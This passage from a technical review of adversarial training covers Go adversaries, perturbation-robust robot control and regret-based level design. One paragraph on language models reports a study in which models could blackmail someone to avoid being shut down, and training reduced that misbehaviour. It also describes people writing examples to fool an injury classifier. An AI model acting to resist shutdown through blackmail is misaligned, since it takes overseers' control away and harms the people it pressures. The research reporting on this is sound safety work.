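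The transformer lost the other game after mishandling a difficult opening known as the Flying Dagger. Early versions of KataGo had the same problem until Wu added positions from that opening to the training. The transformer had not trained on those positions. Choosing training positions by hand can therefore improve results against ordinary opponents who play into them. The Flying Dagger is a particular opening sequence, while rings can form in many sizes and places.

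KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that provides computer analysis of Go, reports that the new networks give much stronger analysis at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. This is evidence of better ordinary play, but it doesn't show whether a new adversary could still win with rings. Another group tested an earlier hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network on ring positions. The hybrid was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

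### Training against many opponents at once

Retraining an agent against a single adversary may only replace one set of weaknesses with another. Czempin and Gleave therefore tried population-based training, in which the main agent trains against several opponents that are also learning. The opponents have the same network design and goal, but each starts from a different random seed. Training alternates between improving the opponents against a fixed main agent and improving the main agent against all the fixed opponents.

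Every opponent trains for as many steps as the main agent, so training with n opponents takes n + 1 times as many steps as training the main agent alone. The hope is that a new adversary will resemble one of the opponents the agent has already trained against. It may also be easier for the agent to learn one generally sound policy than a separate response to each opponent when there are many.

Czempin and Gleave tested the method in two simple games. They trained each main agent for 25 million steps, then trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million. They did not test the agents against adversaries that had beaten earlier agents.

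In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score points by hitting each other with a beam. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to outscore agents trained by ordinary self-play. It needed almost twice as many to outscore agents trained with 80 opponents, which took 81 times as much training as the self-play agents.

The advantage also disappeared when the adversaries trained for longer. They eventually beat the population-trained agents on average, but their results against the self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, so the self-play agents ended up looking more robust. Czempin and Gleave attribute this to unstable training of the adversaries. The self-play agents also varied widely, and some were hard to exploit from the start.

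The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, one of which is the target. Only one player knows which, and the other has to infer it from that player's movements. The attack found no effective adversary in the original version. The researchers then let the players send each other messages from a set of 50 symbols. The messages have no effect on the game, so the best response is to ignore them, but they give an adversary another way to confuse its victim.

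In Simple Push with messages, an adversary in the informed role earned nearly twice the usual return against a self-play agent. Training the main agent against two opponents brought its return under attack close to a self-play agent's return in normal games. The adversary then had to train for at least as many steps as the agent had to do better than normal opponents. Training against populations of 4, 8 or 16 opponents gave no clear further benefit, possibly because Simple Push has only a few basic strategies.

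There is little evidence on how this training affects ordinary play. In Simple Push, average returns at the end of training differed by less than 3% between the methods, but each agent was playing its own training opponents, so a stronger agent could have earned the same return as a weaker one because it faced stronger opponents. Games between population-trained and self-play agents would have been a more direct test, but Czempin and Gleave do not report any for Laser Tag.

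The method may also work less well when agents share a weakness, as the Go programs did with rings. Eighty copies of KataGo trained from different random seeds might all misjudge rings and never build them on purpose. To include opponents that do, the population would need some agents trained differently, for example against a frozen copy of the main agent.

### Similar results with language models

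Adversarial training has had similarly mixed results with language models. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt, then retrained it on examples that people had written to fool it. After retraining, people using a search tool took 26 minutes on average to find a new failure, up from 13. On randomly drawn continuations, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could not have detected even a large change. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Anthropic's Claude models on fictional dilemmas similar to a test in which a model could, for instance, blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Misbehaviour on that test fell from 22% to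 15%, then to about 3% when the training answers explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with more data. But training on these test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, matched the improvement on the test and led to better audit results.

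## Training with adversarial disturbances and its effect on ordinary returns

Some adversaries push a walking robot mid-stride or add noise to its sensor readings. Ordinary episodes usually contain neither, so an agent facing such an adversary trains partly outside the support of P. In some experiments, this training raised the agent's clean return, which is its average return with the adversary switched off. In others, it cut the clean return by more than half.

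### Forces that try to topple a robot

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots that would still work when the simulator was slightly wrong. They argued that a modelling error acts like an unexpected force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, an extra force acts on the feet against the direction of motion. A robot that can withstand many harmful forces might therefore cope with unfamiliar friction, and researchers would not have to list every possible difference in advance.

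The agent μ and the adversary ν play a zero-sum game with the objective

max over μ of ( min over ν of E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] ),

where r_t is the agent's reward at step t and the adversary receives −r_t. This is a worst-case objective like that of a robust Markov decision process, but a learned adversary only approximates the minimum. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Freeze the adversary and train the agent for several iterations.
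2. Freeze the agent and train the adversary for several iterations.

The designers choose where the adversary can push and how hard. It acts on the foot of Hopper, a one-legged robot, and on the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. The limit on force matters because an adversary that is too strong can always make the agent fail, and training becomes unstable. With a force limit of zero, the method is ordinary training.

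Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents per task with each method and tested them without disturbances. On average, the adversarially trained agents earned higher returns than the ordinary ones on four of the five tasks. The fifth, balancing a pendulum, was easy for both. Results for the best agent from each method were mixed. Adversarial training raised the best return from 5,093 to 5,444 on HalfCheetah and from 5,418 to 5,854 on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, but lowered it slightly on Swimmer, from 358 to 354, and on Hopper, from 3,614 to 3,590.

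On Swimmer and Hopper, the average return was higher because the weaker training runs did better, while the best agent did not improve. Returns on Hopper also varied much less from run to run. Training with the adversary seems to have made a good policy easier to find, which is useful when many runs end badly. But a developer who trains 50 agents and keeps the best would have gained nothing on those two tasks.

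Pinto and colleagues then froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it. The adversarially trained agents kept more of their return under these attacks, though the new adversaries applied the same kinds of force as the old ones. A more demanding test changed the robots' mass and friction, which had stayed fixed during training. The adversarially trained agents again did better, including at most combinations of mass and friction for Hopper and HalfCheetah, so training against forces also helped with a different kind of change. The comparison did not include agents trained with domain randomisation over mass and friction.

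### Why one adversary may not be enough

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* how training against a single adversary can make an agent less robust. In their example, a robot learns to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always blows from the north, the robot can learn to lean north, and the lean may topple it when the wind stops or turns.

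The researchers let the adversary add its own commands to the agent's motor commands, with up to a quarter of the agent's maximum strength. They trained several pairs of agents and adversaries from different random seeds, then swapped the adversaries. Each agent did well against the adversary it had trained with but very badly against those from other runs. The agents were therefore much less robust than their returns at the end of training suggested.

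Agents that trained against three adversaries, with one drawn at random for each episode, also did well against adversaries from other runs. Like the opponent populations in the previous section, the three differed only in their random starting points and training experience. They may simply have been weaker, since each took part in only a third of the episodes. Vinitsky and colleagues answer this objection by testing the agents without an adversary, on robots whose mass and friction had changed.

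The table shows average returns over ten training runs. The first number in each cell is the return on a grid of masses and frictions, and the second is the return on eight further tests that changed the friction of individual body parts. Domain randomisation had an advantage on the grid because it trained on the same ranges of mass and friction.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant (four-legged) |
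|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1,182 / 472 | 5,659 / 5,592 | 6,336 / 2,908 |
| One adversary | 1,094 / 913 | 5,593 / 5,664 | 6,349 / 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 2,039 / 1,598 | 5,912 / 6,046 | 6,432 / 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 2,021 / 1,565 | 6,323 / 6,406 | 6,438 / 3,203 |
| Domain randomisation | 2,662 / 1,636 | 3,864 / 3,656 | 6,743 / 3,613 |

A single adversary made almost no difference on the grid, though it helped on Hopper's eight further tests. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that Pinto and colleagues got better results from one adversary because they had chosen by hand where it could push. Three adversaries helped on every robot, but only slightly on the Ant grid. They nearly matched domain randomisation on Hopper's further tests but did worse on the Hopper grid and on Ant.

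On Hopper, returns in the eight further tests peaked at three adversaries and then mostly declined up to eleven, the largest number tried. Total training was the same each time, so each adversary got less of it as more were added.

On HalfCheetah, the agent trained with domain randomisation learned to run well at low friction but did badly elsewhere. On the ranges it had trained on, its return was 32% lower than that of an agent trained without friction changes, so training had failed to find a better policy that existed for its own training distribution. When the researchers changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 times the standard value to 0.5–1.5 times, domain randomisation became the most robust method. The populations did well with either range because they did not use it in training.

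These figures don't show what happened to the clean return, because the HalfCheetah and Ant grids leave out standard friction and the Hopper average combines standard conditions with many others.

### Learning only from the worst episodes

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) come closer to testing robustness transfer because they measured success on random draws from the training distribution. They used six control tasks, from balancing a pole to making HalfCheetah run, and randomized properties such as mass, length and friction for each episode.

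They compared two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two methods designed to improve generalisation, EPOpt and RL². EPOpt runs the agent on a batch of random levels and then learns only from the 10% of episodes with the lowest reward, so it acts as a simple adversary restricted to the support of P. RL² has no adversary, but gives the agent a memory so that it can work out during an episode how the current robot behaves.

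The second column of results combines three tests in which the settings differed from those in training.

| Method | Success on the training distribution | Success on changed settings |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| RL² with A2C | 46.3% | 33.5% |
| RL² with PPO | 29.9% | 21.4% |

Packer and colleagues conclude that the plain algorithms generalise better overall than the specialised ones. Training on varied levels was enough for fairly good results on new ones. EPOpt with PPO is an important exception and a clear case of robustness transfer, because it cut PPO's failure rate on random levels from 29.4% to 14.9%.

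EPOpt improved PPO on the three tasks with continuous actions, nearly doubling its success rate on Hopper from 40%, but made it worse on the other three tasks. When both methods used a network with memory, EPOpt succeeded on 15% of random levels and plain PPO on 41%.

EPOpt with A2C may have failed almost completely because it had too few updates to learn the tasks, and hard levels may have had little to do with it. EPOpt collected 100 episodes before each update, so 15,000 episodes of training allowed only about 150 batches. PPO can take many learning steps from one batch, but A2C normally takes one.

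### Noise in the agent's observations

Other adversaries alter only what the agent observes. For instance, a car may steer into a wall because a small GPS error makes the wall seem a metre further away than it is. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formally defines this problem. In each true state s, the adversary shows the agent a false state ŝ from a set B(s) of states close to s. The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the effect of that action depends on s.

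Zhang and colleagues found that attacking an agent during training, the obvious way to defend it, often made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. In one earlier attempt with the video game Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, this kind of training raised the agent's score under attack from −21 to −5.

They instead trained agents to act similarly on similar observations. Their method rests on a bound. If π(s) is the agent's distribution over actions in state s, the most return that an adversary can take away is at most

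α × max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(s), π(ŝ)),

where D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of actions. The constant α depends on the rewards and the discount factor γ:

α = 2 [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] × (largest absolute reward).

The bound explains why keeping actions similar under noise protects a policy, but it is too loose to guarantee much. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800. No policy could lose more than 200 in return, so the bound is informative only if the noise changes action probabilities by less than about 1%.

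In training, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

ordinary loss + κ × average over visited states s of ( max over ŝ in B(s) of D′(π(s), π(ŝ)) ).

Here D′ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. It is easier to compute than D and gives an upper bound on it. The weight κ sets the importance of consistency. The agent still learns from true observations which actions earn reward, and the adversary appears only in the penalty. Zhang and colleagues report that the penalty noticeably improved performance in several environments even without an attack.

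*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) returned to training under attack. It alternates between training the agent and training an adversary that alters the agent's observations, much as Pinto and colleagues did with an adversary that applied forces.

### Clean and attacked returns

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compared several of these methods on four simulated robots. They measured each agent's clean return and its returns under six kinds of observation noise. The table shows the clean return followed by the lowest of the six, which a stronger attack might reduce further.

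| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (PPO) | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Worst case only (ARPO) | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
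| BAR-PPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

SA-PPO uses the penalty of Zhang and colleagues. RADIAL-PPO bases its penalty on calculated limits on how far noise can change the network's output, and WocaR-PPO also estimates the agent's worst-case return. BAR-PPO is Li and colleagues' own method. ARPO trains the agent only to maximize its return against the strongest adversary.

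Attacks greatly reduced the ordinary agents' returns, but random noise within the same limits lowered them by only 1% to 12%. On Ant, random noise reduced the return from 5,381 to 5,329, while the worst attack reduced it to −3,107. Random errors of this size in a robot's sensors would therefore rarely resemble the adversary's noise, so the return under attack is a poor guide to how the robot would perform.

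ARPO protected the agents against attacks but reduced their clean return by 32% to 72%. SA-PPO gave more protection than ARPO on three of the four robots, with little or no loss of clean return. Its clean return was 14% higher than ordinary PPO's on Hopper, 5% higher on Walker2d, 5% lower on HalfCheetah and almost the same on Ant. Results for RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO varied more, and RADIAL-PPO's clean return was 46% lower on Walker2d. Returns varied greatly between episodes for many of these agents, so small differences mean little.

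### Atari agents and changes to the image

Protecting an agent against one kind of noise does not necessarily remove the underlying weaknesses. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2022) looked for patterns that mislead agents playing Atari games. The method computes a faint pattern that would change an ordinary agent's action on one random frame of a game, then adds the same pattern to every frame that another agent sees.

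The table shows the drop in score for agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty, as a percentage of the drop caused by always choosing the worst action.

| Game | Random noise of the same size | Pattern from an ordinary agent in the same game | Pattern from an ordinary agent in a different game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 2% | 40% | 55% |
| Pong | 2% | 100% | 66% |
| BankHeist | 6% | 76% | 24% |

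The failures transfer between agents trained with different methods and on different games. This suggests that adversarially trained agents still rely on some of the same fragile visual cues as ordinary ones. However, each result comes from ten episodes. Korkmaz also chose the size of the patterns so that random noise of that size would do little harm, not to match the limit used in adversarial training, so the agents may still have been robust within that limit.

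A second experiment changed the game image in ways that don't depend on any agent. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered the image's brightness and contrast, blurred it, compressed it, rotated it by a few degrees or shifted it by one or two pixels. Ordinary agents were already fragile, and in BankHeist a rotation of 1.4 degrees eliminated almost their whole score.

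Over a wide range of brightness settings, the adversarially trained agents' scores collapsed almost completely, while the ordinary agents' scores barely changed. Korkmaz found similar disadvantages across ranges of contrast, rotation and compression. This may be because adversarial noise mostly adds fine detail to an image, so training against it gives agents no practice with changes in brightness, which affect large areas evenly.

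The pattern has exceptions. In BankHeist, ordinary agents lost 98% of their score under blurring, while agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty lost only 0.3%. Agents trained with RADIAL, the other adversarial method in the comparison, still lost 99%. In many of the other tests at fixed settings, every agent lost nearly all of its score, so it is unclear from those tests which training method was better.

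*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites this work as evidence that adversarial training harms generalisation, which is true for changed images. The agents had never trained on rotated or brightened frames, so we can't tell from their worse performance on those whether they fail more often on ordinary frames.

### Does robustness have to cost ordinary return?

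Training with adversarial disturbances sometimes lowers ordinary returns. Suppose a coloured light shows an agent whether the goal is to the left or the right, and an adversary can make red look green and green look red. An agent that follows the light with probability q, and otherwise goes the other way, succeeds with probability q without interference and 1 − q when the colours are swapped. Always following the light therefore succeeds 100% of the time without interference and 0% of the time under attack, while guessing succeeds 50% of the time in both cases. No training method can avoid this trade-off, because the agent can't tell from its observation whether the colours have been swapped.

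Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with three states, in which the policy that is best without an attack gets no reward under attack, but random actions still get some. They use it to prove that there may be no single policy that does best against the strongest adversary from every state.

But if the noise is too weak to make red look green, the agent can always follow the light and lose nothing. Li and colleagues assume that, in general, no allowed noise changes which action is best. The best ordinary policy is then also the best policy under attack. They attribute ARPO's low clean returns to the way it trains.

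Training improves a policy in small steps. Some policies between a poor robust policy and a good one may be very vulnerable to noise. In ordinary training, their returns can be high enough for the agent to pass through them. The strongest adversary makes those returns very low, so each step towards the good policy lowers the return, and training stops at the poor one. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies got stuck this way.

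Their experiments support this account. When they added the ordinary objective to ARPO's, the clean return on Walker2d doubled from 2,095 to 4,206, and the worst attacked return nearly doubled from 1,270 to 2,496. If ARPO had found the best policy for its own objective, training partly for another objective could not have improved the attacked return this much. Both returns also rose on Hopper. On Ant, the clean return rose from 1,709 to about 5,400, but the worst attacked return fell from 1,648 to 1,185.

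One of the attacks raised the ARPO agent's return on Hopper from 2,101 to 3,156, far more than chance would explain over 50 episodes. Since the agent did better when an adversary disturbed its observations, its policy must have been far from the best one for undisturbed observations.

BAR-PPO uses a milder adversary, which chooses the noise that most changes the agent's actions rather than the noise that most lowers its return. Across the four robots, this change alone raised clean returns by 75% to 156% over ARPO's, and worst attacked returns by 4% to 209%. The full method also includes the ordinary objective, and it avoided most of ARPO's loss in clean return. Its clean return was above ordinary PPO's on Hopper and Walker2d, 4% below on HalfCheetah and 7% below on Ant.

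A smaller loss of return may still be unavoidable. BAR-PPO agents lost between 34% and 64% of their clean return under the worst attack. If the noise never changed the best action, some policy would lose nothing, so either training has not found that policy or the noise does sometimes change the best action for these robots. For most walking robots, noise must change the best action at least slightly, because the best force to apply at a joint usually depends on the joint's angle.

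Defences that don't involve adversarial training can also lower ordinary returns. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested filters that clean up observations before they reach an already trained agent. The benchmark covers 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, with six agents in two environments, spacecraft landing and highway driving. A score of 1 equals the agent's return with no attack and no defence.

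For one landing agent, the strongest attack lowered the score to 0.59, and a filter that averaged the last three observations raised it to 0.75. The same filter lowered the score of a highway agent, which the attacks had barely affected, from about 1.00 to 0.54. A filter meant to detect suspicious observations lowered it to 0.15. Both filters distorted observations that the highway agent needed. The agent might have adapted if it had trained with the filter in place, but the benchmark does not yet include adversarial training.

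Another highway agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and defence. Mohan and colleagues count highway driving as largely robust, but an agent that took the same actions whatever it saw would get the same score.

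## Training on levels chosen by an adversary

Pinto and colleagues limited how hard their adversary could push, because an adversary without limits can always make a robot fail. Such a limit is harder to set for an adversary that designs levels, since a single block can make the goal of a maze unreachable. Most of the methods below instead change the adversary's reward.

### Why an adversary builds impossible mazes

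In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues trained a neural network to build mazes by placing the blocks, the start and the goal. In one version, the network's reward was the negative of the agent's return, so it learned to build mazes with unreachable goals. An agent can't learn anything from such a maze, because every policy gets a return of zero.

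The same thing happened with Hopper, the one-legged robot. The adversary could twist the robot's joints with a tenth of the agent's strength at first, and with all of it after 300 iterations. At full strength, the adversary drove the agent's return to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training.

Dennis and colleagues solved this by rewarding the adversary for regret. The regret of policy π on level x is

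regret(π, x) = V(π*, x) − V(π, x),

where V is the expected return and π* is the best policy for that particular level. Take three mazes in which a quick solution earns 0.9.

| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Adversary's reward for failure | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent has mastered it | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Solvable, but the agent fails | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

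At first, an adversary rewarded for failure earns the same reward from the walled-off maze as from the solvable one. But if the agent learns to solve the solvable maze, the adversary's reward there falls to −0.9, while the walled-off maze still gives it 0. Training therefore pushes the adversary towards unsolvable mazes. An adversary rewarded for regret gains only from the solvable maze, and only when the agent fails it.

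In *PAIRED*, Jaques and Dennis (2021) explain that regret also favours the easiest levels that the agent can't yet solve. In later versions of these mazes, reaching the goal after T steps earns 1 − T/250. If the agent always fails, its regret is 0.96 on a maze that the best policy solves in 10 steps, but only 0.6 on one that takes 100 steps. The adversary should therefore start with short mazes and move on to longer ones as the agent improves.

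### PAIRED: estimating regret with a second agent

The best possible return on a level is usually unknown. The method of Dennis and colleagues, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. The agent that the developers actually want to train is the protagonist. Training repeats four steps:

1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. Both agents play it several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
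4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this estimate, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

Using the antagonist's best return makes the regret estimate more accurate when the two agents are equally good. Suppose solving a maze earns 1, and each agent plays it four times with a 50% chance of success each time. The antagonist has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, so the estimate is about 0.44 on average, close to the true regret of 0.5. Using the antagonist's average return instead would give an estimate of zero on average.

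If neither agent can solve a maze, the estimate is zero even if the maze has a solution. The search for bad football positions had the same limitation.

### Replaying and editing random levels

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, did without a network that builds levels. Their method draws levels from the ordinary generator and chooses which ones the agent should play again:

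1. At the start of each episode, either draw a new level or replay an old one. With a fixed set of training levels, replays become more common as the agent sees more of the set.
2. Let the agent play the level and learn from it.
3. Score the level by how badly the critic mispredicted the reward during the episode.
4. Choose levels to replay mostly by their scores, but partly by how long ago the agent last played them, because an old score describes an earlier version of the agent.

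The critic's error at step k is

δ_k = r_k + γ V(s_{k+1}) − V(s_k),

where r_k is the reward, γ is the discount factor and V(s_k) is the critic's prediction in state s_k. For an episode of T steps, the score is

(1/T) Σ_t | Σ_{k ≥ t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k |,

where λ controls how much later errors count.

This score measures surprise and does not estimate regret. The reasoning is that an agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on levels at the limit of its ability, so the critic is often wrong there. On levels much too hard for the agent, it always fails, the critic learns to predict failure, and the score falls.

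Selection can concentrate heavily on one level. In the main Procgen experiments, scores determined 90% of the replay probability, and a level's weight was its rank to the power −10. The second-ranked level therefore had about a thousandth of the first's weight, and the first received almost 90% of the replays until the ranking changed.

In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) made two changes to bring this method closer to minimizing regret. They replaced the score with estimates of regret, and they trained the agent only on replayed levels. In this robust version, the agent plays a new level only so that the method can score it. If half the episodes are replays, the agent learns from half the data it collects.

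*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds a way to make new levels from old ones. After the agent replays a level with high estimated regret, ACCEL makes a few random edits to it, such as adding or removing a block. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL stores the level if its estimated regret is high enough. This resembles the maze search of Ruderman and colleagues, except that the agent keeps learning during the search.

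ACCEL is based on the assumption that a small edit usually changes regret only a little. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested how much the edits matter by replacing the edited levels with an equal number of new random levels. The average score on a set of test mazes fell from 0.79 with random edits to 0.58 without them. When a trained network chose the edits, the score was 0.74, which was no better than random editing.

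### What the minimax-regret guarantee covers

Suppose training reaches a Nash equilibrium between the agent and the adversary. For PAIRED, robust replay and ACCEL, the agent then has a minimax regret policy, one that achieves

min over π of ( max over x of regret(π, x) ).

PAIRED also requires the adversary and the antagonist to be a best response as a pair, meaning they couldn't do better by changing their policies together.

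Low regret on every level limits the failure rate on random levels. Let success earn 1 and failure 0, and suppose the agent's regret is at most r on every level that the training distribution P can produce. Then

p ≤ p(best) + r,

where p(best) is the average, over levels drawn from P, of the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve on each level. If 0.1% of random mazes have a walled-off goal, the others have reliable solutions and r is 1%, the failure rate is at most 1.1%. The earlier bound, which used the worst-case failure rate, gave no useful information if even one maze was unsolvable.

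Dennis and colleagues also prove the stronger result that the minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level if two conditions hold. First, there must be a single policy that succeeds on all of these levels. Second, the rewards for success must differ from each other by less than the gap between success and failure, and so must the rewards for failure.

The rewards in the later maze experiments don't meet this condition. An agent that reaches the goal at the last possible step earns 0, the same as an agent that fails. If the shortest solution takes 200 of the 250 steps, failure adds only 0.2 to the regret. A policy with a worst-case regret of 0.2 could therefore fail in every maze of this kind.

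Training may also never reach an equilibrium, and Jiang, Dennis and colleagues stress that they have no proof that it does. The antagonist may be far from the best possible player, and the replay methods can choose only among levels that the generator or the edits have produced. All of the methods estimate regret instead of using its true value.

Even a true minimax regret policy can do badly on random levels. The next table adds numbers to an example from the appendix of *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, with ten equally likely levels. The policy that does best on level 1 gets nothing on level 2, and vice versa, so an agent that can't tell the two levels apart has to compromise.

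| | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 3 to 10 | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 1 | 0.3 | – | – |
| Minimax regret policy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Alternative policy | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The alternative policy earns three times as much on random levels, but it is ruled out under minimax regret because of levels 1 and 2. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues use the example to show that learning from random levels can move an agent away from the minimax regret policy, so their robust version doesn't learn from them. A developer who wants a low failure rate on P might prefer to keep learning from random levels.

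The original replay method has only a weak guarantee. If a share q of its training episodes are regret-maximizing replays and returns lie between 0 and 1, its worst-case regret at equilibrium is within 2(1 − q) of the lowest possible. With q = 0.5, that margin is 1, which is the largest regret any policy can have, so the guarantee excludes no policy.

### Results on random levels

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel used Prioritized Level Replay to train agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game in the easy setting, then tested them on 100 new levels. The baseline drew uniformly from the same 200 levels, which is domain randomisation with a limited supply of levels. Averaged over the 16 games, replay's return on new levels was 28% higher than the baseline's, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 games. In the hard setting, the average return was 35% higher.

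In six of the games, success earns 10 points and failure earns none, so the average return on new levels gives the failure rate.

| Game | Uniform sampling | Prioritized Level Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Leaper | 58% | 32% |
| Ninja | 40% | 28% |
| CoinRun | 14% | 12% |
| Jumper | 43% | 42% |
| Maze | 45% | 45% |
| Heist | 72% | 71% |

The differences in the last four games are small enough to be due to chance. In Heist, both agents solved slightly fewer new levels than Keshari's random player.

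The results for Leaper and Ninja show that robustness transferred to randomly drawn levels. The agents still failed on about 30% of new levels, so the results don't show whether the method removes rare failures. The gains from replay also added to those from changing the images that the agent sees. One such image-changing method, UCB-DrAC, improved returns by 30% on its own and by 76% combined with replay.

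In two MiniGrid environments, replay also beat uniform sampling when both could draw on the full set of levels, which suggests that choosing levels well does more than make up for having only 200 of them. In one of these environments, an agent trained with replay on 6,000 levels did better than an agent trained uniformly on about 4 billion. However, these experiments used only three or four training runs per method.

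Parker-Holder and colleagues ran a test on 7 × 7 grids where touching lava ends the episode. The test levels were close to randomly generated ones. The random generator places between 0 and 20 lava tiles, and the test levels had exactly 0, 10 or 20.

| Training | No lava | 10 tiles | 20 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| PAIRED | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Robust replay | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
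| ACCEL | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

ACCEL scored highest, but on the grids with lava it led domain randomisation by only about one standard error over five training runs. Robust replay did about as well as domain randomisation on those grids, and PAIRED did worse.

Selecting levels made a much larger difference when the random generator mostly produced impossible ones. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) gave agents instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square" in a grid of rooms. They drew the instructions and the rooms independently, so most combinations had no solution, for example because there was no ball. On a large random sample of problems, agents trained with domain randomisation solved almost none. Agents trained with robust replay and ACCEL had much higher, similar average success rates, but ACCEL did better than robust replay on the problems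 where agents succeeded least often.

Training on the test distribution, if it is available, can be as effective as training on levels chosen by an adversary. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained a two-legged walker on terrain with stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground, then tested it on a standard course that generates random obstacles. The ACCEL agent scored 236 and the domain randomisation agent scored 24. But an agent trained directly on the standard course scored 239, with about half as many training steps as ACCEL. Domain randomisation's low score therefore partly reflects the very broad range of terrain it trained on, much of it too difficult to learn from. ACCEL's advantage is that the same agent also coped well with more extreme versions of some of the obstacles.

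### Results on hand-designed mazes

Most studies of these methods test agents on a small set of mazes that people designed to be difficult. One, called Labyrinth, is a spiral, and another, called Maze, has many dead ends. The next table gives success rates in those two mazes from Dennis and colleagues, then average scores from the two later papers, as percentages.

| Test | Domain randomisation | Reward for failure | PAIRED | Robust replay | ACCEL |
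|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues, Labyrinth | 0 | 10 | 40 | – | – |
| Dennis and colleagues, Maze | 0 | 0 | 18 | – | – |
| Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 8 mazes | 40 | 0 | 20 | 60 | – |
| Parker-Holder and colleagues, 12 mazes | 62 | 5 | 39 | 71 | 88–90 |

Rewarding the adversary for failure gave very poor results in both later comparisons, as expected from the argument about impossible mazes. Parker-Holder and colleagues took the underlying results for that method and for PAIRED from the earlier experiments. The original replay method, which also learns from new random levels, averaged 50% in the 8-maze test.

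The average score on a hand-designed maze set does not estimate the failure rate on P, because it weights every maze equally, regardless of how often the training generator would build a similar one. The choice of mazes can also change how methods rank. In the 8-maze test, domain randomisation averaged 0.8 and PAIRED 0.5 on SixteenRooms and LargeCorridor, but they averaged 0.1 and 0.2 on Labyrinth and Maze2. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues also tuned their training settings on three of the eight mazes, so the results for those three may be too optimistic.

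Some of the test sets include mazes from a different random generator than the one used in training, so they are random tests on a changed distribution. On one of these, PerfectMaze, robust replay scored 0.6 and domain randomisation 0.3. In the later comparison, ACCEL scored 0.88 to 0.93 and domain randomisation 0.45.

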